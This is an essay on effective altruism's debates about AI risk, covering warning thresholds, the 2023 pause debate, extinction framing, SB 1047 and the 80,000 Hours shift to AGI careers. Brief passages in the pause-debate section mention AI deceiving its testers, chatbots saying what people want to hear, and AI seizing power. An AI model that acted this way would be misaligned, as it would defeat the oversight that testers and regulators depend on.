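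A reader replied that even if transformative AI was twenty or thirty years off, AI would be doing impressive things by 2033, so few people would call the warnings foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counterargument. Another reader thought impressive and apparently harmless products would have the opposite effect, because people benefiting from AI would conclude that the "doomers" had tried to slow down something wonderful. How people judge the warnings therefore depends on whether AI becomes visibly dangerous as well as visibly powerful.

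### How likely must the danger be?

A simple rule shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a warning does an amount of good B if the danger is near, and an amount of harm C if it is not. If p is the probability that the danger is near, the warning does more good than harm on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (B + C)

If a true alarm does 20 times as much good as a false one does harm (B = 20 and C = 1), the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. Ó hÉigeartaigh is concerned that the harm is larger than it looks. If lost credibility raises C to 5, the threshold becomes 5/25, or 20%. The 2022 post put the chance of "crunch-time" at just over 30%, which is above both thresholds. Someone who puts it at 10% should speak up if C is 1 but not if C is 5.

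These values of B and C are invented, and the formula leaves out several things that matter in practice. One is the chance that a warning fails, since B is the value of a warning that works. If a true alarm has only a one in four chance of changing what governments and companies do, its expected value falls from 20 to 5, and with C at 5 the threshold rises to 50%.

The rule also treats the warning as something that happens once. Suppose a false alarm in 2023 would halve the value of a true one in 2035, from 20 to 10. If the danger is certain to come by then, and somebody would be there to warn of it, the harm from the false alarm is the usual 1 plus the 10 lost later. The threshold becomes 11/31, or about 35%. Colbourn's example shows how warnings can pile up. In 2023 he thought there might be only months left to act. Almost three years later, in *AI Risk timelines*, Colbourn (2026) wrote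 that it was "way past crunch time" and gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving that year. He argued that, with the whole world at stake, campaigners should set their deadline at the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, not a 50% chance. That is sound advice at a threshold of 5%, but someone who follows it should expect the deadline to pass without AGI nine times out of ten.

People who have heard only the word "extinction" will probably see the warning as a false alarm if a year passes uneventfully, even though such a year does not refute a 10% forecast. This is a good reason to state the probability from the start, and a reason to doubt Colbourn's advice about caveats.

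A true warning can also do harm if it speeds up the race to build AI, as a commenter had feared in 2022. If the acceleration does 2 units of harm whether or not the danger is near, the threshold rises from 5% to 3/21, or 14%. But regulators and testing institutes that governments set up after an early alarm may still be there when the danger comes, so a warning that is ten years early could do some good and C could be close to zero. Anyone who uses the rule has to guess at these effects, and the guesses can change the answer more than any plausible disagreement about timelines.

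### Would a pause help?

Even a justified alarm does little good unless people can do something useful in response. The obvious candidate was slowing AI development, and in September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism invited eleven people to debate it on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In his announcement, *Debate series*, West (2023) thought the March letter was unlikely to stop AI development but credited it with drawing a lot of attention to the idea of slowing down.

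Nobody defended the six-month pause that the letter had asked for. The blogger Scott Alexander, who summed up the debate in *Pause For Thought* (2023), called it a compromise that people had signed in support of various other positions. Most of them expected companies to spend more than six months preparing for their next big model anyway. A short pause could also make things worse. Chips would keep improving while nobody trained larger models, so AI might advance in one jump when the pause ended instead of gradually, and researchers would have less chance to find faults in weaker systems first. The companies most willing to comply would be the ones that cared most about safety, and they would lose ground to the rest.

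The participants who did want a pause wanted a different one. Some would save it until just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have the best models to study. If the leading country is two years ahead of its rivals then, it can stop for almost two years without being overtaken. But that moment would be hard to recognise. Commenting on West's announcement, a supporter of an early pause compared this plan to walking towards a cliff in thick mist and intending to stop at the edge. A critic replied that every test of a new model makes the danger easier to see, and that the results could persuade sceptics like himself.

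David Manheim preferred a pause that lasted only until governments had set up an agency to approve large models, as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Alexander thought such an agency would probably be far too cautious, which is a serious fault in housing or medicine but may be tolerable if the alternative is extinction. Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended a complete stop. An AI that can deceive its testers would get past the agency too. But a complete stop becomes harder to enforce every year, because better chips and more efficient methods reduce the equipment a dangerous system needs.

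Nora Belrose, a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, opposed them all in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She argued that people make complex systems safe by trying them, finding faults and correcting them. A pause would confine alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align pretty well. She cited the years before GPT-3, when researchers had no general system to experiment on and produced theories that she considered useless or misleading. She also argued that a jump might follow a pause, calculating that chip performance per dollar would grow sixteenfold in ten years if it doubled every two and a half. She expected a real pause to leave out some countries, drive the least careful researchers there, and turn into a "highly politicized culture war issue" with little connection to the state of safety research.

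Her opponents replied that a well-behaved chatbot might only have learned to say what people want to hear, so its good behaviour was poor evidence of how more capable systems would act. Manheim pointed to the international ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer as proof that countries can give up something useful. Belrose thought most such treaties fail, and that enforcing one on AI would risk global tyranny.

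Much of this concerned whether governments should adopt a pause, but some commenters saw that whether effective altruists should campaign for one was a separate question. One thought that asking for a pause showed the public that a speaker was serious, since it is hard to warn that a technology may kill everyone without asking anybody to stop building it. Another expected the main benefit to be a stigma on reckless development, which could arise without a workable law. Holly Elmore, who was organising protests outside Meta's office in San Francisco, argued that the movement was used to dealing quietly with companies and officials and had neglected the public, which already disliked AI. According to the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, forum users gave her contribution 263 points and Belrose's 141. These scores suggest interest in public campaigning but are weak evidence of how many readers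 were persuaded.

Afterwards Manheim concluded that the participants mostly agreed on values and disagreed about what would happen. Those who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause. Alexander only partly fits this pattern. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought a world without AI had a better than even chance of catastrophe or steep decline within a century, mostly from engineered diseases and social decay. He therefore favoured short, carefully designed pauses and was wary of long ones. Colbourn eventually left the movement. On his X profile, he calls himself "Ex-EA" and blames the movement's "anti-Pause, pro-Anthropic stance".

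### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted good relations with the people who study present harms, but by then many of them regarded the warnings as harmful. According to *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people assess large risks in public debate, the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues made the same criticism of effective altruism by name. They think talk of doom "sells too well" and makes misinformation, biased algorithms and the loss of creative work seem trivial beside the end of humanity. They add that it steers investors towards philosophers who study future threats and away from the communities that AI is already hurting.

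*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) gathers complaints from researchers who work on AI's present harms and from people on the alignment side. The first group resented that companies had fired some of their colleagues for raising problems, and that many of those companies were now investing heavily in alignment. They thought the alignment side was better organised and better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people near power. Some also pointed out that talk of extinction benefits the companies, because it makes their products sound powerful, attracts staff and investors, and may give them a say in writing the rules. People on the alignment side disputed that they had more resources and complained that critics called them alarmists or cultists instead of answering them. The underlying disagreement was about probability. If the chance that AI escapes control is negligible,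 any attention to it is wasted, but if the chance is 10%, it is hard to call that attention a distraction.

Still, one part of the charge, that reading about extinction makes people worry less about bias and job losses, can be tested directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology. One group read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT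 rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower any rating of immediate harms. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the smaller effect was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Participants in every group rated immediate harms well above catastrophe, both for AI's capability to cause them and for their likelihood.

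One result in the second experiment was what the critics would have predicted. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the effect fell just short of statistical significance after correction. Hoes and Gilardi measured it again in the third experiment with a larger American sample and found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance.

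This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people indifferent to bias and misinformation. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further, saying that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments can't support that, because participants read five items in one sitting, while the critics were complaining about months of coverage. Survey respondents can also rate every danger highly, whereas a minister planning one summit or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can push documented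 harms out of view.

The record of funders and lawmakers in 2023 is mixed. When the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November, three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days before the summit, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in its previous grant, made in 2021. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. So funding for that work continued after warnings of extinction became front-page news. It might have grown faster without those warnings, or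 general excitement about AI might have raised both kinds of spending, and no experiment has tested either possibility.

### Did the backlash come?

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with its members. Two of the four directors who voted him out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and many people in Silicon Valley saw a coup by zealots who were afraid of the company's own technology. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. The law firm that OpenAI hired to review the dismissal attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety. By then the episode had damaged effective altruism's reputation in the technology industry. It differed from the backlash that Ó hÉigeartaigh had described,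 because no forecast had failed and the public letters had little to do with it.

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down, and submit to audits. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and large technology investors fought it, and some opponents called it a law against science fiction. Altman had signed the statement on extinction fifteen months before OpenAI opposed the bill. The legislature passed it by a wide margin in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest models and ignored whether they were used in risky settings, but he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe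 before acting.

Supporters of the warnings can point out that a bill of this kind reached the governor within eighteen months of the pause letter, while Belrose can cite the quarrel over it as the start of the politics she had predicted. Neither point shows that the warnings came too early. The companies and investors who fought the bill had money at stake and would probably have opposed such rules whenever they appeared.

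Most of the public did not mobilise after the warnings, but they did not turn against the people who gave them either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that about 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, and that this share had stayed roughly level. But AI ranked low when people listed the problems that mattered most to them, and few searched the internet for "AI extinction" even after the letter, the statement and the summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers, who work for advocacy and communications groups, also tested messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children did best, and warnings about extinction did worst in every demographic group.

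Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about something unlike anything in their experience. These are general findings from psychology, and a low score in a message test does not show which of them, if any, explains it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did stir the public because audiences had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities.

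Politicians may respond differently. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the EA Forum, agrees that warning of extinction is the wrong way to build public pressure. But it reports that three people at the campaign group ControlAI used that warning to get more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected these politicians to feel foolish by 2028 if the danger still seemed remote. His prediction remains untested, because 2028 has not arrived and the political attacks on the movement in 2026 came while AI was advancing quickly.

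## 2025: career advice turns to AI, and the pressure on individuals

In 2023 campaigners asked governments and AI companies to change course. In March 2025 the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours told its readers that it would concentrate on helping the arrival of AGI go well and would do little or no research on careers in other fields. This kind of mobilisation is the most demanding for individuals, because changing careers can take years while signing an open letter takes a minute.

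### What 80,000 Hours decided

Niel Bowerman, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, announced the change on the EA Forum in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). The staff thought it plausible that AI companies would build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They saw a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms had settled, and thought they could help more people do so. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but now considered it more urgent.

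Bowerman cited four kinds of evidence for the date: the combined forecast on Metaculus, an analysis of the limits to AI's growth by the research group Epoch AI, the views of insiders at AI companies, and a review of the arguments by Convergence Analysis, whose author was about to join his staff. A forum user, David Mathers, objected to the Metaculus forecast. He argued that a system could meet its definition of AGI by passing some tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a person, none of which requires staying coherent for days or weeks, something models were still bad at. Bowerman agreed that the question was a "mediocre proxy" and said he had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. His colleague Cody Fenwick said the forecast had moved from about 2057 in March 2022 to 2030. For its own planning, the organisation used a definition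 from Google DeepMind, under which AGI does as well as at least half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

In April Bowerman published tentative plans for each part of the organisation's work.

| Programme | Plan in spring 2025 |
|---|---|
| Articles | New ones only on subjects that bear on AGI; old ones stay online but may be less prominent |
| Podcast | About 80% of episodes on AI, up from roughly 12 of 38 in 2024 |
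| Job board | A higher bar for jobs outside AI, and more automated selection of those in global health, climate and animal welfare |
| Individual advice | Still open to people interested in any of its top problems, with a higher bar for those not mainly interested in AI |
| Headhunting | No change, since it already concentrated on AI |
| Career guide | Still about general principles, though AI might come up sooner |

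When choosing subjects, the staff would ask how much the work helped AI go better, whether or not it was about AI. They could still cover pandemic prevention, because AI may increase the risk of pandemics. Bowerman did not think everyone should work on AI, and he encouraged others to start advice services for the fields his organisation was leaving.

The podcast has since shifted further towards AI than planned. In late November 2026 its six newest numbered interviews were all about AI, including one on recruiting founders for safety nonprofits and *Julian Gewirtz on the AI risks that actually scare Beijing*. 80,000 Hours has also grown. Its *Half-year update* for late 2025 reported 50 staff, and about 20 more joined in the first half of 2026. Its article on AGI by 2030 now gives a better than even chance of AGI by 2035.

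80,000 Hours still covers causes other than AI. The menu of its *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* lists nine AI career paths first, including policy, technical research, security and advocacy, followed by others such as journalism and nuclear security. Its core problems still include factory farming, global health and climate change, listed below losing control of AI and extreme concentration of power. Co-founder Benjamin Todd published a new edition of the organisation's career guide in May 2026, with two added chapters on AI. He says most of the book describes methods that readers can apply to any cause.

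### Objections and replies

Many commenters feared that the movement would lose its best way of bringing in new people. One, Rockwell, accepted the new direction but wanted a separate organisation to pursue it, because smaller groups could not quickly replace an advice service that had built up trust and search traffic over thirteen years. Fenwick replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a second website, but that the existing one did not convey how urgent the staff thought AI was. He later added that the organisation had no separate part to spin off.

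Romain Barbe described how the loss might hurt AI work itself. He found 80,000 Hours while looking for a career that did good, and was fairly sure he would have skipped a site about AI. He later translated its career guide into French, and by 2024 the largest share of his donations went to AI. Arden Koehler, who ran the website, conceded that the audience might shrink. She hoped to attract others, such as older people who respond to urgency, and argued that careers differ so much in impact that a smaller audience could still do more good. Neither side had data on how many readers would leave.

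A second group doubted that one cause deserved so much emphasis. The forum user zdgroff worked on AI full time and thought it was probably the most pressing problem, but did not want a central organisation to stake nearly everything on that judgement. He wrote that timelines had shortened, but that it was not obvious the case for an existential risk had become stronger, because there were also signs that progress might be more gradual. He cited survey results in which about 30% of effective altruists said they would not have joined if the movement had not worked on their favourite cause. Koehler agreed that the ranking was uncertain. She thought the organisation's first duty was to help people find the careers in which they could do the most good, and its best guess was that more of them should try working on AI.

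Nick Laing was hurt that the announcement barely acknowledged the people it would alienate, and thought it made a carefully considered decision look careless. Bowerman apologised, but said his organisation's purpose was to solve the world's most pressing problems, not to bring people into effective altruism. The Centre for Effective Altruism said it would continue to promote the movement's principles without committing to one cause.

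Håkon Harnes applied Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry about credibility to 80,000 Hours, which he said might look foolish for years if AI levelled off at an impressive but ordinary level. Another commenter asked why nobody counted the reputation 80,000 Hours would gain by being right. Koehler accepted the risk, writing that slow progress would probably be bad for the organisation's influence but good for the world, and that she would still be glad to have stated its uncertain view at the time.

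In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, published on its own site, the organisation said it would look for signs that the strategy was failing but set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing it. The forum user untanglerfish wanted a public promise to return to a broad focus if investment in AI fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated test by 2030. The 2022 fire alarm post had not set any such conditions.

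Geoffrey Miller thought the organisation was still too hopeful. He saw no credible way for the transition to AGI to go well, so he wanted the organisation to campaign for a complete halt. He also blamed it for sending idealistic young people to AI companies, where they made the firms look responsible without slowing them down. Koehler was less pessimistic about alignment and more pessimistic about persuading the whole world to stop, but she said working out how a long pause could succeed fell within the new strategy.

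JWS, another commenter, worried that the staff would hear too little disagreement and asked them to interview thoughtful AGI sceptics, such as the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet. The podcast held its first debate in 2026, between Katja Grace and Tom Davidson. But they debated whether to worry more about AI systems seizing power or about people using AI to seize it, and both favoured slowing down.

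### Work now or train first?

Anyone persuaded by the new advice still has to decide whether to start at once or first build career capital, meaning the skills, credentials and contacts that make a person more useful later. Suppose someone who starts now does 1 unit of useful work a year. If they train for four years instead, they do nothing useful in that time and 3 units a year afterwards. If AGI arrives after T years and ends the chance to help, the totals are:

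start now: T

train first: 3 × (T − 4), or nothing if T is less than 4

The two are equal when T is 6. Training first is better than starting at once if AGI arrives later than that, and worse if it arrives sooner. Nobody knows T, so suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in year 3 or year 15.

| | AGI in year 3 | AGI in year 15 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| Train first | 0 | 33 | 16.5 |

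Training comes out well ahead, losing only 3 units if AGI comes early and gaining 18 if it comes late. If the two dates are equally likely, starting now is better only if work in the early case counts more than 6 times as much. It may count for more, because fewer people would be ready to help. If the early date is three times as likely as the late one, work in the early case needs to count only a little more than twice as much. If work counts equally in both cases, starting now is better only if the early date is more than 86% likely.

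This comparison makes training look safer than it is, because it assumes that the person who starts now learns nothing at work and stays at 1 unit a year for ever. If they too reached 3 units a year after four years in the job, they would do 37 units by year 15, compared with 33 for the person who trained. They would also be ahead in the early case. Todd's guide for 80,000 Hours, *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do*, says that a job in the field is often the best way to gain skills and contacts. Training first therefore makes most sense for people who cannot get such a job yet, or whose job would teach them little.

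The length and quality of the training matter too. A two-year course with the same benefit would yield 3 units if AGI arrived in year 3, the same as starting work at once, and far more than starting at once in the late case. A four-year course that only doubled a person's output would yield 22 units by year 15, and work in the early case would then need to count only about 2.3 times as much for starting now to be the better choice.

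The example also assumes that useful work stops when AGI arrives. Todd expects unusually good opportunities to continue for one to ten years afterwards, while people decide how to use it. If AGI arrived in year 3 and work remained useful for another five years, training would produce more, 12 units to 8. He advises readers to plan for a period of 4 to 15 years and thinks a year of training that makes someone 30% more productive is probably worthwhile. The extra output would make up for the lost year of work about 4.3 years from the start of training, so his advice holds for almost all of that range.

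Todd suggests that people under 24 should usually build career capital, people over 30 should use the skills they have, and those in between could do either. Someone with work experience might spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. Someone starting out will often need one to three years to learn a skill such as policy work, cybersecurity or machine-learning engineering, and may do well to finish college.

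In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in May 2026, Todd described three scenarios: AI might automate AI research within a couple of years, it might do so in the early 2030s, or progress might stall for decades. The first leaves the least time to prepare, which is a reason to concentrate on it. But a student who started college in 2026 might not have graduated by then, while somebody who has worked in government for ten years might be 10 or 100 times as able to help. Todd therefore suggests planning for a date somewhat later than the shortest forecast. In *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast from the same month, he said people should ask when their own impact will peak. If impact is ability multiplied by the difference each unit of ability makes, it peaks when ability is growing by the same percentage each year as that difference is shrinking. A new graduate's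 ability grows faster than a senior official's, so their impact would peak at different times under the same forecast.

### Is there room for more people?

Todd estimates in his guide that only a few thousand people work full time on the risks of advanced AI, compared with millions who work on problems such as climate change or international development. Some specialities are tiny. Tom Milton, who runs a British hardware laboratory, thinks that about 50 engineers worldwide work on ways to verify how AI chips are being used. Any international agreement to slow AI development might need such methods. The field could use many more people, judging by how neglected it is.

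But a field can be small because it has few jobs. One effective altruist argued in 2026 that AI safety was already extremely competitive and that another person in a long queue added very little. The worked example leaves this out because it counts the work a person does, not the difference they make. If the runner-up for a job would have done 0.9 units a year, the person who gets it adds only 0.1, plus whatever the runner-up achieves elsewhere. Training to become the stronger candidate doesn't help much either if several others have done the same.

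Competition for places on the training programmes seems strong, though the number of applicants per place is unclear. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists funded courses, fellowships and research placements for outsiders, most of which don't require a doctorate or publications in machine learning. Application windows are short, and many winter programmes had closed to applications by October. Madeleine L's *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* (2026) collects tips from an effective altruist conference in Oxford that September. The main tip was to "do things", ideally with other people, which is easier for somebody who already has colleagues or a mentor.

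Employers, meanwhile, say they cannot find the people they need. Coefficient Giving offers founders of AI safety organisations between $200,000 and $2 million to get started, without requiring early results, and has a list of dozens of organisations it would like somebody to create. Max Nadeau, who works on these grants, says the difficulty is finding people to take the money. *80 000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* reports that roughly half of the people employers eventually hired through 80,000 Hours' searches had never been in its database of candidates. Todd says many organisations mostly lack managers, accountants, recruiters and people who can explain the problem to the public.

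The shortage of founders may help explain the queue of applicants, because without founders and managers there are fewer jobs for beginners and fewer people to supervise them. An experienced manager who starts an organisation might create ten posts, while a tenth good applicant for one research fellowship may change almost nothing. This is a reason to recruit for particular gaps, and it weakens the case for telling every young effective altruist to move into AI.

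Todd warns that "daily confrontation with existential stakes can be overwhelming" and tells readers to look after themselves. Others in the movement advise against rushing into a poorly suited AI job, or treating this as the time to be a hero. In the 2025 thread, Conor Barnes, who worked on the job board, quoted a friend's remark that described his own feelings: "I hate that this is the timeline we're in." Such remarks show that some people feel the strain, but not how common it is. 80,000 Hours says that thousands of people have changed careers because of its work, but that total covers every cause and doesn't show how many gave up a degree or a job and then found no place in AI. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, a post for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) said it would be "fantastic" if readers could switch to AI full time, but added that most people can't.

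### Members who work on something else

The movement's preferences had been shifting for years before the announcement. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, global health and poverty dominated the early surveys of effective altruists, which first asked about causes in 2015. AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily since the survey first included them. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, AI risk drew level with global health at the top. But for each cause on the list, at least half of respondents thought it should receive significant resources, so the survey did not show a consensus for dropping everything else.

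The most active members lean furthest towards AI and other long-term risks. In an earlier *EA Survey*, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their top rating only to these causes, and 13% only to causes that help people or animals soon. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26% and 31%. Active members may have heard more of the arguments and found them convincing, or people who disagree may drift away and stop answering surveys. There is some evidence that people change their minds. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* found that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% towards protecting the long-term future. All these surveys came before the 80,000 Hours decision, so they cannot measure its effect.

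In 2026 one member who worked outside AI explained on the EA Forum why taking part in the movement had become less worthwhile. At its conferences, people in other fields increasingly spent their time describing their work to people who could rarely help or who looked down on it. They also saw fewer grants and fellowships they could apply for. Many agreed that AI was the most important issue of the time but did not plan to start again in AI, because they had doctorates, jobs and friends in other fields, often as a result of following effective altruist advice from a decade earlier. A global health specialist with time for two conferences a year might do better to attend two on global health.

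Another member replied that money for other causes was growing. Coefficient Giving had added $175 million to the $100 million it already planned to send through GiveWell for 2026. Probably Good, a career advice charity that covers many causes, had listed 148 jobs in four days, only ten of them classed as AI safety. The first member admitted overstating the decline in funding but said that individuals still had fewer openings than five years before. Both can be right, because a large grant for bednets doesn't give a researcher more colleagues.

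The same member asked why anyone outside AI should stay in a movement that had settled how to do the most good. Koehler had answered a similar charge about 80,000 Hours by pointing out that organisations have always needed some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. Her reply explains how 80,000 Hours can narrow its work while the wider movement keeps debating, but it is less help to people who relied on 80,000 Hours to take part in that debate. *80 000 hours pivots to AI*, written by a newcomer who thought the shift might be justified, still expresses unease that the organisation made it with so little outside input.

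Noah Birnbaum helped run the effective altruist group at the University of Chicago, which asked students who finished its introductory course to apply for advice from 80,000 Hours. The group had described this as guidance on all kinds of careers. Even before the announcement, the organisers had become uncomfortable with that description because they knew how strongly the advisers favoured AI. Now they expected to stop sending students there. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought the new arrangement was a substantial improvement. If the advisers held strong views about where their advice led, it was "far better to be honest about this" than to merely appear open. Another commenter, Jason, answered that advisers first have to decide whether they are counselling a client or recruiting for a cause. On this view, a recruiter should tell people plainly what the job is, but a counsellor can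 privately think AI matters most and still help someone pursue something else, just as a therapist can withhold personal opinions without being dishonest.

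## 2025: whether AI leaves other causes worth working on

When 80,000 Hours turned to AI, its staff still thought some people should work on other problems. But at a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area, effective altruists working outside AI often wondered whether their projects still had a point, and some potential funders had similar doubts.

The worry assumes that if AGI is near, work on malaria or factory farming is useless or almost useless, because AI will soon solve these problems, kill everyone, or change the world so much that present plans no longer apply. This is a stronger claim than ranking AI first, since someone can think AI is the most important cause and still believe that bednets save children.

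In July 2025 Hayley Clatterbuck and a co-author at the research group Rethink Priorities published a reply. They mostly accepted that AI would have enormous effects and asked whether that made other work useless.

### Solved, destroyed or overtaken

In the hopeful version of the claim, superintelligent AI that does what people want will eradicate malaria and end factory farming. Clatterbuck and the co-author answer that even if this happens in five years, the results of working on other causes until then are worth having. They also doubt that a shortage of intelligence holds most causes back. HIV drugs already work extremely well, but political changes in the United States have cut funding and services that got them to patients. They cite an estimate that political failure of this kind will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030.

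They suggest asking what a project needs besides new ideas, such as money, new laws or a change in what people want, and whether its opponents will also have AI. Meat companies, for example, will use AI to defend factory farming, while no industry will use it to oppose work against malaria. AI that follows the wishes of most people alive today might even make factory farms larger and more profitable.

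A commenter thought the authors underestimated the technology. The commenter argued that AI could design a much cheaper way to make meat without animals, and that investors could fund many factories at once, so building enough of them might take only a couple of years. One of the authors agreed that factory capacity was not the main obstacle and thought laws and people's reluctance to eat such meat mattered more, but was unsure what people would do if it became far cheaper than ordinary meat.

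Another objection in the reply is that the hopeful version's case for leaving malaria to AI would also justify leaving AI safety to AI. This objection only partly works, because the hopeful version assumes aligned AI, and people can't leave alignment to an aligned AI that doesn't exist yet.

The pessimistic argument is that misaligned AI will kill everyone, so nothing else matters unless people prevent it. Clatterbuck and a co-author point out that a nuclear war would also wipe out most of what people achieve today, yet few conclude that all other work should stop. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons and 1 in 10 from AI. That hundredfold difference is a good reason to spend more on AI. But on Ord's figures there is still a 90% chance that AI causes no such catastrophe, in which case work on health and animals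 will have been worth doing. Even if a catastrophe does happen, work that helped people before it will have been worth something.

Others expect so much upheaval that they would rather save their money and wait until things are more stable. Clatterbuck and the co-author reply that there is always a case for waiting to learn more, that a field loses its experts when work stops, and that some knowledge will stay useful. For example, findings about whether chickens can suffer will probably hold whatever AI does to the poultry industry. They add that if AI is as likely to help a plan as to hinder it, the two possibilities may cancel out. This is less convincing for detailed plans. A campaign for a particular farming law in 2040 could easily lose all its value if AI transforms agriculture first, and it is hard to see how AI could double that value.

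### The premises they share

Clatterbuck and the co-author find the same chain of reasoning behind all three versions:

1. The value of the future depends on how the AI transition goes, and other causes have little independent effect.
2. If so, the only effective thing to do is to make the transition go well.
3. Only direct work on AI, such as safety research, does that.

They dispute the first two steps together by doubting that so much depends on AI. The transition may consist of many changes, spread over years and across countries, instead of one event that ends in utopia or extinction. They cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1951 that, barring the unforeseeable, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. It ended with none of them, and conventional weapons and ordinary diplomacy still mattered. One failed forecast about the bomb is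 weak evidence about AI, which might do research and run institutions, as a bomb cannot. But the objection holds as long as the transition is slow or uneven enough for other work to have effects of its own.

Against the third step, they argue that AI work may fail or do harm. If the future is too unpredictable to plan a health programme, it may also be too unpredictable for much AI policy, and some safety work may speed up the technology it is meant to control. Work in other fields can also improve the transition. Research on animal minds could influence the material that AI systems learn from, and countries that cooperate against pandemics may find it easier to cooperate in an AI crisis. This reasoning could justify almost any worthwhile project, since most make society a little healthier or more stable, but the claim is only that such projects help, not that they are the best way to prepare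 for AI.

### Two years or twenty

How much AI reduces a project's value depends partly on when the project's benefits arrive. Suppose one health programme would save 100 lives two years from now, while another, which trains doctors and builds clinics, would save 400 lives twenty years from now. Suppose also that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within two years and a 90% chance within twenty. All these figures are invented. The table gives the number of lives each programme would save on average.

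| | No AGI | AGI always makes the programme pointless | AGI makes it pointless half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays off in two years | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Pays off in twenty years | 400 | 40 | 220 |

The slow programme loses nine tenths of its value if AGI always makes it pointless, but less than half if AGI does so only half the time. The quick programme keeps most of its value in both cases. Two people with the same AGI timelines could therefore choose different programmes because they disagree about what AGI will do to health care.

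One commenter applied the point to bednets, which last about three years. On this view, AI gives donors a reason to stop buying bednets only if they expect it to end malaria or cause human extinction within about four years.

### Useless or outweighed

Another commenter thought the reply had missed the main argument for AI work. Most people who put AI first think it is important enough to outweigh other projects, not that those projects are useless. Clatterbuck and the co-author had deliberately left that comparison out, calling it too big for one article.

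For the donor with $5.5 million in the early debate, the guess about what the AI grant achieves matters much more than the guess about how far AI undermines bednets. On the original figures, spending the money on AI would save eight times as many people in expectation as spending it on bednets. If AI takes away a fifth of the value of bednets, the ratio rises to ten. But if the grant also achieves only a tenth of what the donor guessed, the two options save the same number of people.

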